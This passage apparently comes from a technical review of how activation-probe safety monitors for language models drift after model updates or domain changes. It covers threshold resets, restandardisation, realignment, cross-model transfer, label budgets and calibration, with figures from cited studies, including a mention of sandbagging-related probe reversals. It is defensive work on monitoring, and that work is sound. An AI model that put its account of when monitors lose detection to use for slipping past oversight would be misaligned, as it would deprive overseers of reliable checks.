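In the earlier worked example, with class means 2 standard deviations apart and T = 2.33, q is 1.36% when 1% of traffic is harmful. If the harmful share then rises to 5%, keeping q at 1.36% requires raising the threshold to 2.77. The false positive rate then falls from 1% to 0.28%, and detection falls from 37% to 22%. Shire and Kim measured similar results on Aegis, where false positives fell to 0.12 to 0.31 of their target and detection fell to 20.5% to 22.9%. On WildGuardMix, detection fell to about 32%.

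The detection rate can never exceed q/π, the flagged share of traffic divided by the harmful share. When a quarter of the traffic is harmful, a detector that flags 1.36% of all prompts can catch at most 5.4% of the harmful ones, and Shire and Kim measured 4% to 7%. The method therefore fails during a wave of attacks, when detection matters most. A drop in the harmful share does much less damage, since even a drop to zero in the example would raise the false positive rate only to 1.36%.

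The deployer can avoid the problem by storing some traffic and running the same prompts through both models, because the share of harmful prompts is then the same for both. If privacy rules or storage limits prevent this, the deployer needs to estimate the new share, which label shift methods try to do.

### Restandardising the inputs

*Restandardisation* recomputes the stored mean and standard deviation of each activation coordinate on the updated model's activations and leaves the weights, the constant and the threshold unchanged. Using the original training prompts, half of which were harmful, it returned the false positive rate to within ordinary sampling error in all seven Aegis cases. Correcting only the means gave about three quarters of the average improvement, but that share is uncertain because most individual improvements were small.

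In eight of the nine cases, the same procedure on ordinary traffic left the false positive rate further from its target than it was with no repair.

The cause is the mix of classes. In a balanced training set, each mean lies halfway between the harmless and the harmful class. In traffic that is 1% harmful, it lies almost exactly at the harmless class. Subtracting this new mean moves harmless prompts to the point where the midpoint between the classes used to be, and every score rises by about

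(½ − π)·D,

where D is the gap between the average harmful and the average harmless score. In the worked example D is 2, so scores rise by 0.98 and the false positive rate goes from 1% to 8.9%.

The Aegis probes had AUROCs of about 0.92, which also corresponds to a gap of 2 standard deviations, and the predicted ninefold rise is within the measured range. The WildGuardMix probes separated the classes better, with an AUROC of 0.97 and a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. The formula predicts a 15-fold rise for them, less than the measured 22-fold and 24-fold rises. Part of the difference may arise because the standard deviations used to scale the scores are smaller when nearly all the traffic is harmless, since the gap between the classes adds little to them. Dividing by smaller numbers stretches the scores.

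A reference set with only harmless prompts causes the same overshoot. One with more harmful prompts than the training set has the opposite effect, lowering both false alarms and detection.

Even with balanced data, restandardisation was less accurate than a threshold reset, which needs only harmless prompts. A deployer who kept the labelled training prompts could also refit a prompt monitor with the old labels. For the updates that Shire and Kim studied, refitting would have gained little, because refitted probes ranked prompts about as well on the new models as the original probes had on the old ones.

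### Mapping the new activations back to the old ones

*Realignment* changes the activations before the probe scores them. The deployer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models to get pairs of activations, h and h′, then fits a map A·h′ + c that approximates h. The probe scores the mapped activations with its old scaling and threshold. This requires the old model or its stored activations.

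There are two common ways to fit the map:

- *Ridge regression* minimises the sum of ‖h − (A·h′ + c)‖² over the prompts, plus a penalty λ‖A‖² that discourages large entries in A.
- A *Procrustes map* allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. After subtracting the means from both sets of activations, the deployer adds up the matrices h·h′ᵀ and factorises the total as USVᵀ (its singular value decomposition). The best map is then A = UVᵀ.

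Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, update, layer and type of probe. In 105 of them, the frozen probe had not lost enough to need a repair. Realignment repaired the other 111 by Duan's lenient rule, which counts a repair as successful if it recovers at least half of the lost AUROC or brings the AUROC above 0.70. The most damaged probes recovered much more than the rule requires. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmful-prompt probes also returned to their original level. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the improvement depends on pairing the activations correctly.

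Duan does not specify how to fit the map, so Shire and Kim tried both ridge regression and a Procrustes map, using 1,000 stored harmless prompts. By Duan's ranking criteria, every realigned probe still worked, as the frozen probes had. But with ridge regression, the false positive rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With the Procrustes map, it was off by that much in six of the nine cases from the first group of updates, four of the nine from the second, and three of the nine fine-tunes Shire and Kim made themselves.

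#### How a repair can restore the ranking and miss the target

The two findings are compatible because Duan judged repairs by AUROC alone. Suppose the map in the worked example gives the correct average for harmless scores but shrinks all scores to 80% of their original scale. Harmful scores then average 1.6, and both standard deviations are 0.8. The AUROC is still 0.92, so the repair would be complete by Duan's rule. At the old threshold, though, the false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.18%, and detection falls from 37% to 18%.

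Regression tends to shrink scores because it reproduces only the part of the old activation that it can predict from the new one. Shire and Kim predicted that ridge regression would reduce the spread of the scores to between 70% and 95% of its true size, and that the Procrustes map would barely change the spread. This prediction failed, so shrinkage may not have moved the false positive rates in their tests.

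Under the Procrustes map, the mean and spread of the realigned scores explained the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every test, so the remaining error was mostly another threshold shift. After realigning a probe, a deployer should reset its threshold, preferably on harmless prompts that were not used to fit the map. An activation can have 4,096 coordinates, so a flexible map fitted on 1,000 prompts may work much better on those prompts than on new ones.

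Realignment is worth the extra work only if the update has damaged the ranking, and even then it may not help. *Fighting the Drift*, another anonymous paper that Shire and Kim cite, found that realignment often closed much of the performance gap between frozen and refitted probes. In some cases, however, the realigned probe stopped improving before it matched the refitted one, or did worse than the frozen one.

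### Moving to a different model

Separately trained models do not share a coordinate system, and their activations may not even have the same length. *Relative representations*, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid both problems by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed list of examples, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector g(x) and compute its angle to each anchor aᵢ:

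rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖·‖g(aᵢ)‖) ).

With 600 anchors, every model produces 600 numbers per input, and a probe trained on one model's numbers can score another's. Rotating a model's activation space or multiplying all its activations by a constant doesn't change the angles between activations. Preparing a new model requires running it once on the anchors, which need no labels.

Bakker and Louizos trained probes to flag unsafe replies, using labels from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. They moved the probes among six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then to three models from other families. They chose which probe to move using labels from the source models but none from the target.

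| Prompts | Same model | Transfer among the six | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| ToxicChat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |

The low AUROCs for BeaverTails are very uncertain because the three newer models gave unsafe replies to only 1.0–4.8% of its prompts, or about 2 to 10 in a test set of 200. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem failed more clearly. On GPT-OSS-20B the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.524, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the activations contained information that the transferred weights could not extract.

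Changing the prompts as well as the model weakened transfer further. Probes moved from BeaverTails to ToxicChat had an AUROC of 0.651, and those moved the other way had an AUROC of 0.796. ToxicChat prompts lay farther from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails prompts did, so the anchors probably need to cover the traffic the deployer expects.

#### Fitting a map between models

The alternative is to realign one model's activations with the other's. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, explain why a linear map is a reasonable choice. A language model computes its output scores by multiplying its final activation h by a matrix Λ. If two models give the same scores for every input, then Λ₂h₂ = Λ₁h₁. As long as the columns of Λ₂ are linearly independent, this can be solved for h₂:

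h₂ = (Λ₂ᵀΛ₂)⁻¹Λ₂ᵀΛ₁h₁.

One model's final activations are therefore a fixed linear function of the other's. But real models agree only roughly, and probes usually read earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover, so developers have to measure how well such a map works in practice.

Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B and fitted a ridge map on about 21,000 unlabelled texts, keeping only the directions that the probes use. These are the AUROCs for the main safety probes:

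| Probe | Qwen2.5-7B (source) | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 |

For jailbreaking, a deployer might not need a transferred probe. A classifier trained on labelled text using only word frequencies scored 0.981 on the same test. Its score fell to 0.828 when harmful and harmless prompts had similar vocabulary, but it still beat the probe transferred to Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 0.778. On toxicity, the transferred probe did better, scoring 0.852 compared with 0.706 for word frequencies.

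#### Which text and which map

The text used to fit the map can determine whether the transfer works. When Lee and Kondor fitted the map from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B on 5,000 film reviews, the toxicity probe scored 0.596 and the jailbreaking probe 0.523. Fitting the map on ToxicChat raised these scores to 0.902 and 0.941. The film reviews were a poor choice only for the safety probes, since a sentiment probe scored 0.966 with the map fitted on them.

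Regression can match two models only along directions in which the fitting text varies, and film reviews seldom resemble toxic requests or jailbreaks. However, the toxicity and jailbreaking tests also used ToxicChat prompts, so the experiment does not establish whether the fitting text must concern safety or only resemble the test data. In either case, a deployer should fit the map on text like the expected traffic, and this text needs no labels.

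*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports good results from Procrustes maps that used only 600 neutral, unlabelled texts from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Across 30 model pairs, the transferred probes had an AUROC 0.108 higher than anchored probes of the kind Bakker and Louizos use, whose median AUROC was 0.712. On XSTest, at a 1% false positive rate, the transferred probes caught 52 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than anchored probes that read a single depth.

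Lee and Kondor found that ridge regression worked better than Procrustes, and that the gap was larger with more data. With 500 pairs of activations, the average AUROC was 0.729 for ridge regression and 0.719 for Procrustes. With 76,000 pairs, including many repeated texts, the averages were 0.864 and 0.744. Procrustes fits a rotation, which has fewer free parameters than a ridge map, so it may be the better choice when data are scarce. The difference between the methods could also explain part of the disagreement about neutral text, because Lee and Kondor used ridge regression for the film reviews. Settling the question would require fitting both kinds of map on both kinds of text.

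Some transfer tests also use labels to choose a layer. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) scores 42 model pairs twice, once with a model's usual probe and once with whichever layer's probe does best on validation data after alignment. A deployer without labelled validation examples can use only the usual probe.

#### A warning sign that needs no labels

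Lee and Kondor also propose a check for probes outside the original 11. It calculates what share of the squared length of the new probe's weight vector lies in the directions the original probes use. Across 18 kinds of content, this share correlated with the AUROC after transfer at 0.74 to 0.80.

A low share is a reason to test a probe, but the probe may still transfer. A privacy probe with a share of only 0.014 scored 0.677 on Mistral-7B when the map kept just the original probes' directions, and 0.929 with an ordinary map of the full activations. Although the transferred probe ranked cases well, Lee and Kondor count such results as silent failures because the transfer had not been certified in advance.

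#### Using the transferred scores

Lee and Kondor then used the transferred probes to control a model's replies. They set a threshold that caught 90% of harmful cases on Qwen2.5-7B. For each prompt, Mistral-7B wrote eight candidate replies, and the system returned the one with the lowest risk score, or refused if all eight scored above the threshold. The share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer fell from 74% to 58%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 5%. The prompts had changed along with the model, so the 58% does not measure how well the threshold transferred. A deployer who moves a probe to another model would still need to reset the threshold on harmless prompts run through that model.

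## How many labelled target examples each repair needs

Harmless examples from a new domain are easy to collect, because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless. But if one message in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who picks messages at random has to read about 1,000 to find a harmful one. The labelling work for a repair therefore depends mostly on how many harmful examples it requires.

The calculations below assume independent cases from the target traffic. Similar cases provide less information. If cases come in groups of m, and the scores within a group have correlation ρ, then n cases provide about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Xiao's 192 calibration replies include eight from each template, so at a correlation of 0.5 they would provide about as much information as 43 independent ones.

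### Finding the sign

A deployer who suspects a reversal can pair each of n harmful cases with a different harmless one and count the pairs in which the harmful case scores higher. If that happens in more than half of the pairs, the deployer keeps the sign, and otherwise flips it. Let a be the AUROC with the right sign, so that a is above 0.5. Each pair favours the right sign with probability a, and the deployer goes wrong only if the observed share drops to 0.5 or below. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (2025) gives Hoeffding's limit on the chance that an average misses its expected value by h or more in one direction, which is exp(−2nh²). Here h is a − 0.5, so

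Pr(wrong sign) ≤ exp(−2n(a − 0.5)²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives n = 1.5/(a − 0.5)².

| AUROC with the right sign | AUROC if reversed | Pairs, Hoeffding bound | Pairs, exact count | Cases per class, normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 150 | About 67 | 43 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 600 | About 270 | 172 |

The bound is conservative because it holds for any bounded quantity. For yes-or-no pairs, the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of error, which is 5.8% with 5 pairs and 3.3% with 7 at an AUROC of 0.8. The last column applies when a deployer compares the average scores of the two classes and can assume that the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, which gives n = 2.71/(Φ⁻¹(a))², where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

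By the Hoeffding bound, the strongest sandbagging reversal on small models (AUROC 0.157) would have taken 13 pairs to detect, and the mildest (0.273) would have taken 30.

Comparing every harmful case with every harmless one uses the data better than comparing fixed pairs. These comparisons share cases, so they are not independent, but Hoeffding also proved a version of his bound for this case. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) applies it to a detector's measured AUROC. The bound has the same form, but n is now the size of the smaller class. The deployer can therefore use thousands of harmless cases and count only the harmful ones towards the number of labelled examples needed.

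Picking the more likely sign is easier than establishing it. The deployer does not know *a* beforehand, and even a useless score produces a majority one way or the other, so a 9 to 8 split among 17 pairs should be treated as inconclusive. At least 13 of the 17 pairs have to agree for the result to be unlikely under chance alone (below 5% in a one-sided test). A detector with a true AUROC of 0.8 passes that test about three times in four.

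Labelling 600 pairs to determine the sign isn't worthwhile when the AUROC is near 0.55, because the detector would be almost useless with either sign. The labels would be more useful for fitting a new direction.

### Setting the threshold without harmful cases

Setting a new threshold requires only harmless examples, but the obvious method often exceeds the intended false positive rate. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 harmless cases. They used the same distributions as the worked example, N(0,1) for harmless scores and N(2,1) for harmful ones. In each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless cases. The true false positive rate was above 5% about half the time, and cross-validation did no better.

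Their remedy works with any detector that outputs a score:

1. Set aside n harmless cases that played no part in training.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, with k the smallest rank for which the sum below is at most δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding the target rate α.

Pr(FPR > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j)·(1 − α)^j·α^(n−j), summed from j = k to n

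The safest choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest harmless score. The sum then reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. If even that exceeds δ, the sample is too small for any guarantee, so the minimum, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) states it, is

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence this gives 59 harmless cases for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate.

A deployer who labels only the minimum number of examples gets the guarantee but misses more attacks. The table assumes a 1% target and uses the worked example, in which a threshold at exactly 1% catches 37% of harmful cases. The second column, for the plain quantile, gives the standard deviation of the true rate as a share of the target, √((1 − α)/(αn)).

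| Harmless cases | Relative error of a plain quantile | Alarms the guarantee allows | Average true rate with the guarantee | Detection at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 58% | 0 | 0.33% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 4 | 0.50% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 14% | 38 | 0.78% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 83 | 0.84% | 35% |

Most deployers can collect 5,000 harmless cases, so the minimum matters mainly for monitors of long agent tasks, where each case is a whole task. With few cases, a deployer can also assume the scores are normally distributed and set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. If the assumption is right, the relative error with 200 cases is about 36%, compared with 70% for a plain quantile. If the upper tail is heavier than a normal distribution's, more data will not correct the resulting error.

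Setting the threshold does not require labelling every harmless message. Suppose the deployer wants a 1% false positive rate and draws 5,000 messages at random, five of them harmful. Harmful messages that score far below the threshold hardly affect where it falls, so the deployer can review only the top 60 or so, remove any harmful ones, and use the fiftieth-highest remaining score as the threshold. Skipping the review would cause only a small error while attacks are this rare. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic has a false positive rate between about 0.9% and 1%.

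Tong and colleagues' guarantee, like the one from *Learn then Test*, covers only future cases from the same distribution.

### Measuring how much the detector catches

Resetting a threshold provides no information about missed attacks. When a detection rate p is estimated from n harmful cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is largest at p = 0.5, where estimating p to within 10 percentage points takes 96 harmful cases and to within 5 points takes 384. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, collecting 96 harmful cases by random review means reading about 96,000 messages.

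Reading only the highest-scoring messages takes far less work. In the worked example, one in 28 messages in the top 1% is harmful. But the detector already catches every case found there, so these cases cannot be used to estimate the share it misses. If the polarity has reversed and harmful scores average −2, a reviewer would have to read more than a million top-scoring messages to find one harmful one. A deployer who found none could easily conclude that there were no attacks.

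Reviewing the lowest-scoring messages as well guards against this mistake. A fuller remedy is to sample from every part of the score range at known rates and weight each harmful case accordingly. Suppose the deployer in the worked example divides traffic at scores of 1 and 2.33 and allocates reviews among the three bands as efficiently as possible. Estimating the detection rate to within 10 points would then take roughly 29,000 reviews, compared with 90,000 for random sampling at the same detection rate. Most of the 29,000 would be needed because harmful messages with ordinary scores are as hard to find as before.

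#### Letting a model do some of the reading

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few trusted labels with many model predictions, and *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to a change of domain. In the basic version, a model classifies every message and people label n of them. The estimated harmful share is the model's average prediction over all messages plus a correction for the model's bias, which is the average of the human label minus the model's prediction on the n labelled messages.

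The saving depends on the model's error rate, e. The variance of the estimate is about π/n without the model, where π is the harmful share, and about e/n with it. When one message in 1,000 is harmful, the basic version therefore saves human labels only if the model makes fewer than one error per 1,000 messages.

McKenzie and colleagues relied on model labels more directly. GPT-4o rated each conversation's stakes from 1 to 10, and the team discarded ratings from 4 to 7 and those the model had little confidence in. Manual checks agreed well with the remaining labels. However, discarding ambiguous cases makes a test set easier than live traffic. The team also acknowledges that its probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes.

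Testers can also write attacks themselves or take them from public collections. This is the cheapest way to get 96 harmful cases, but the resulting detection rate applies only to those kinds of attack.

### Fitting a new direction

A simple model gives an idea of how many examples a new direction needs. Suppose the weight vector is just the difference between the two class averages, and the activations vary independently in k directions with a standard deviation of 1. Let D be the true distance between the class means. Random error in averages over n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless examples adds about k(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) to the squared length of the weight vector without helping to separate the classes, so

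AUROC ≈ Φ( D² / √(2(D² + k(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))) ).

The table takes k = 100 and D = 2.33, for which a perfectly estimated direction would have an AUROC of 0.95.

| Harmful examples | AUROC with as many harmless examples | AUROC with 1,750 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Extra harmless examples help most when harmful ones are scarce. An unlimited supply of harmless examples would remove only the 1/n₀ term, which in a balanced set helps as much as doubling both classes. The absolute values are only illustrative because the effective number of directions in a real model is unknown.

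Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found much the same pattern in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to recognise spam and on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of positive and negative examples or all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. Detection at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains shrank to 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for honesty.

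These averages cover the five probe designs with the highest AUROCs, which a deployer could not have identified without test labels. The extra negatives also gave no clear benefit in another domain. On text messages, they raised the email spam probes' AUROC by 0.012 but lowered detection by 3.1 points. Negatives from the source domain are therefore a poor substitute for harmless examples from the target, which are just as easy to collect.

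Artificial positives can supplement a small collection of real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write new spam from 1 to 10 real examples. Doubling the collection this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Expanding it to ten or twenty times its size made the probes worse on average, probably because they learned the style of the generated text. Spam is also easy for a language model to imitate, and a rare form of misbehaviour may be harder.

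#### Starting from the old probe

A deployer seldom has to train a detector from scratch. McKenzie and colleagues took probes trained on synthetic conversations and continued training them on samples of the target data, half of them high-stakes. Thirty-two examples were enough to improve the average AUROC. With 256 examples, these probes still beat probes trained on target data alone, but by a smaller margin.

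The original probes already ranked those targets well, so this improved a detector that already worked. If the old direction ranks the target backwards, training has to undo that first, and training a new probe from scratch may be better. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, finding the 16 harmful messages for a balanced set of 32 would take about 16,000 readings by random review.

#### What fifty examples can do

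*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) fitted directions that separate right answers from wrong ones in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each direction was the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science exam, with one right and three wrong answers per question. Doubling the number of questions left accuracy at 60.6% for one model and lowered it from 67.8% to 65.6% for another. A logistic regression probe trained on the original 200 answers came within 2.1 percentage points of the averaging method.

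The estimate stabilised with 50 questions, but the resulting detector was weak, with an AUROC of 0.693 when Armstrong and colleagues scored single answers instead of choosing among four. The method also needed more than 50 labelled questions in total, because they chose the layer using a fifth of the test questions.

The new directions were also specific to their domain. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, directions fitted on the science exam raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points over the model's own probabilities. Directions fitted on 50 TruthfulQA questions raised it by 38 to 45 points on the same three models. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible end to a passage, the science directions lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points. A deployer who refits for one target should therefore expect to label more examples for the next.

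### Correcting the probabilities

*Platt scaling* learns only two numbers, the slope A and intercept B in σ(A·s + B), so it can work with few labels. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, measured how few labels it needs for classifiers of emotion in text. They moved classifiers among three datasets and judged them by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Before any correction, the moved classifiers' Brier scores were on average 0.112 worse than those of classifiers trained on the target dataset. Fitting only the intercept on the full validation sets reduced this gap to 0.031, and fitting both the intercept and the slope reduced it to 0.029.

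They then repeated the correction with 25, 50 and 100 labels. The number needed varied with the target:

- For XED, a set of film subtitles, about 50 random labels did nearly as well as the full validation set of 2,810.
- For GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments in which some emotions are rare, random samples had to be larger because small ones often contained no positive example. When the sample was certain to include both classes, 25 were enough.
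- For BRIGHTER, a set of social media posts, more labels barely helped. Its full validation set had only 115 texts, but the remaining error came at least partly from classifiers that ranked the texts differently, which no increasing map can correct.

Getting labelled examples of both classes is a much harder problem for safety detectors. To have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful case, a random sample needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − π) cases, rounded up, where π is the share of cases that are harmful. That is 59 cases if 5% are harmful and 2,995 if one in 1,000 is. Selecting a set number of harmful and harmless cases avoids this problem but distorts the fitted probabilities. If half of the fitting sample is harmful but only one message in 1,000 is harmful in use, the deployer has to subtract ln 999, about 6.9, from the fitted log-odds to correct them.

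#### When to spend labels on recalibration

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether a deployer can use the *accuracy gap* between two domains to predict whether an old probability map will still work. The accuracy gap is the difference between the domains in the share of answers that are correct. The test used 13 language models as judges. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains, giving 1,176 transfers from one domain to another.

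In the main group of 448 transfers, the gap had a correlation of only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) with the change in Brier score after a Platt map was moved to a new domain. The correlation was 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

Their counterexample shows how the accuracy gap can fail. In the original domain, a judge gives half of the answers a score of 1/4 and the other half 3/4, and these scores are accurate probabilities that the answers are correct. In a new domain the scores have the same distribution, but the answers scored 1/4 are correct three times in four, and those scored 3/4 only once in four. Half of the answers are correct in both domains, so the accuracy gap is zero, yet the ranking has completely reversed and the AUROC has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25.

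Sixteen labelled target examples were more useful than the gap. Afrin and Shihab compared Platt scaling with *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds by a single number. The table shows the share of transfers in which each method worsened the Brier score.

| Map | Fitted on 24 source labels | Fitted on 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

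Target labels helped both maps, and the simpler map did no more harm than the other in either column. Afrin and Shihab did not allow a negative slope in their Platt maps, so the maps could not flip a reversed score. Without that restriction, Platt scaling can flip the score, but then the sign of the slope must also be estimated from the labels, and 16 labels are too few for that unless the AUROC is far from 0.5.

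Proving that an old map has failed takes many more labels than fitting a new one. Afrin and Shihab also built a statistical test that rejects a map when its error must exceed a set limit. Reducing the uncertainty of each average to 0.05 would take 1,266 labels per domain, and with 1,024 the test detected only 13% of the bad maps.

Better probabilities do not guarantee better decisions. In a separate test, Platt scaling fitted on other domains pushed many scores below a fixed cutoff of 0.5, and the average decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A deployer who changes the calibration map therefore has to change the threshold too. In the video experiments of *Have I Seen Enough?*, using labels for recalibration improved accuracy only when the base rate had changed, and otherwise made it slightly worse.

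#### A separate correction for each cluster

Separate maps for different groups can improve the ranking because they move the groups relative to each other, whereas a single map for all cases can improve it only by changing the sign. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a detector that trains only on harmless text. The detector sorts the training activations into clusters and scores a new case by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, so that unusual cases score high.

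Unfamiliar harmless text is also unusual. When Chen and colleagues added two new harmless domains to the test, one version of the detector had AUROCs from 0.265 to 0.750 on six models, three of them below 0.5. They then gave each cluster its own scale and offset, fitted on 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. The AUROCs rose to between 0.962 and 0.986.

The correction worked because harmful cases and new harmless cases tended to fall into different clusters. It used examples from the same two harmless domains as the test, so a third domain might need its own labels. The number of labels needed is set as a percentage, so it grows with the collection, and 1% of a collection of 50,000 would be 500 labels.

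### The costs side by side

The numbers are for 95% confidence where the calculation involves a confidence level.

| Task | Data needed | Number | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the sign | Harmful cases, each with a harmless one | 17 pairs at an AUROC of 0.8 or 0.2; 150 at 0.6 or 0.4; 600 at 0.55 or 0.45 | Ranking loss; the threshold, which needs a reset after a flip |
| Set a threshold | Harmless cases only | At least 59 for a 5% rate or 299 for 1%; about 5,000 for a relative error of 14% at 1% | Ranking loss or reversal |
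| Measure detection | Harmful cases from the whole score range | 96 for a margin of 10 points; 384 for 5 points | Anything by itself, but it shows whether a repair worked |
| Fit a new direction | Harmful cases and many harmless ones | Gains from 16 harmful cases when the old probe works; about 50 to start afresh, plus a test set | The next change of domain |
| Correct the probabilities | Both classes, with a known base rate | 16 to 50 | Ranking loss |
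| Correct each cluster | Harmful cases and new harmless ones | 1% of each in the one test | Harmless domains that are still unfamiliar |

### A labelling plan for one deployment

Suppose a company opens its chatbot to a new group of users who send 100,000 messages a day. It expects one message in 1,000 to be harmful. The company scores prompts with a frozen probe and wants a 1% false positive rate. The expected results below come from the worked example.

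1. **Set the threshold (60 reviews).** The company scores 5,000 random messages, reviews the top 60 and removes any harmful ones, probably about two. The fiftieth-highest remaining score becomes the threshold. If the top 60 contain many more harmful messages than expected, attacks are more common than the company assumed.

2. **Check the sign on real traffic (600 reviews).** From one day's messages, reviewers read 300 at random from the highest-scoring 1% and 300 from the lowest-scoring 1%. If the polarity is right, they should find about 11 harmful messages at the top and none at the bottom. If it has reversed, the numbers swap. Five harmful messages at one end and none at the other would be enough, since a score unrelated to harm would put all five at that end only once in 32 times. With an AUROC of 0.6, however, the top 300 would contain less than one harmful message on average, so finding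 none at either end settles nothing.

3. **Measure detection on written attacks (192 prompts).** Testers write 96 attacks of the kinds the company expects, and a harmless prompt on the same topic for each. These need no review because the testers know the labels. The 96 pairs settle the sign for any AUROC above about 0.63 or below 0.37, and the 96 attacks give the detection rate at the new threshold to within 10 points.

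4. **Choose the repair.** If the sign is right and detection is adequate, the company keeps the probe. If both checks show a reversal, it flips the sign and repeats the first step on the same 5,000 messages, now reviewing the 60 that used to score lowest. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, or the oracle-threshold test shows that no threshold would catch enough, it needs a new direction.

5. **Refit if necessary (no new labels at first).** The company trains on 48 of the written attacks with their matching prompts and the 5,000 traffic messages, counted as harmless apart from those the reviewers removed. It keeps the other 48 pairs for testing, which gives a margin of about 14 points on detection. The harmful messages from the second step are better kept for testing too, because reviewers found them only where the old probe gave extreme scores.

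If the score ranks only the written attacks or only the real ones backwards, the company should not reverse it for all traffic. It should then measure AUROC separately for each kind of attack, and the cheapest next step is to collect more real harmful cases of the kind that ranks backwards. Without a reversal or a refit, the plan takes 660 reviews and 192 written prompts. It does not measure the detection rate on real attacks, because doing so to within 10 points would still take tens of thousands of reviews.

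## What domain adaptation offers when there are no labels

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that adapts a classifier trained on labelled source data to a target domain, which often has no labels. Most of its methods are older than language model probes, and researchers have tested them mainly on images and ordinary text classifiers. Each method relies on an assumption about what stays the same between the two domains. The table lists these assumptions and what each method can repair when its assumption holds.

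| Method | Assumption | Threshold | Probability map | Direction | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift correction | Only the class shares change | Only a cutoff on the probability | Yes | No | No |
| Importance weighting | The chance of harm given an input stays fixed, and the source data cover the target inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, by refitting | Yes, by refitting |
| Feature matching | Aligning the two domains also aligns their classes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not reliably |
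| Self-training and entropy minimisation | The detector is already mostly right on the target | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Temperature scaling | Probabilities are too extreme, or too cautious, by the same factor as on the source | Not a cutoff of 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Average thresholded confidence | Low confidence goes with errors as it did on the source | No, it only estimates accuracy | No | No | No |

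### When only the share of harmful cases changes

Label shift leaves the detector's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) unchanged. If a share π of the target traffic is harmful, the alarm rate is again

a = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR.

The deployer can count alarms without any labels, and solving for π gives

π = (a − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

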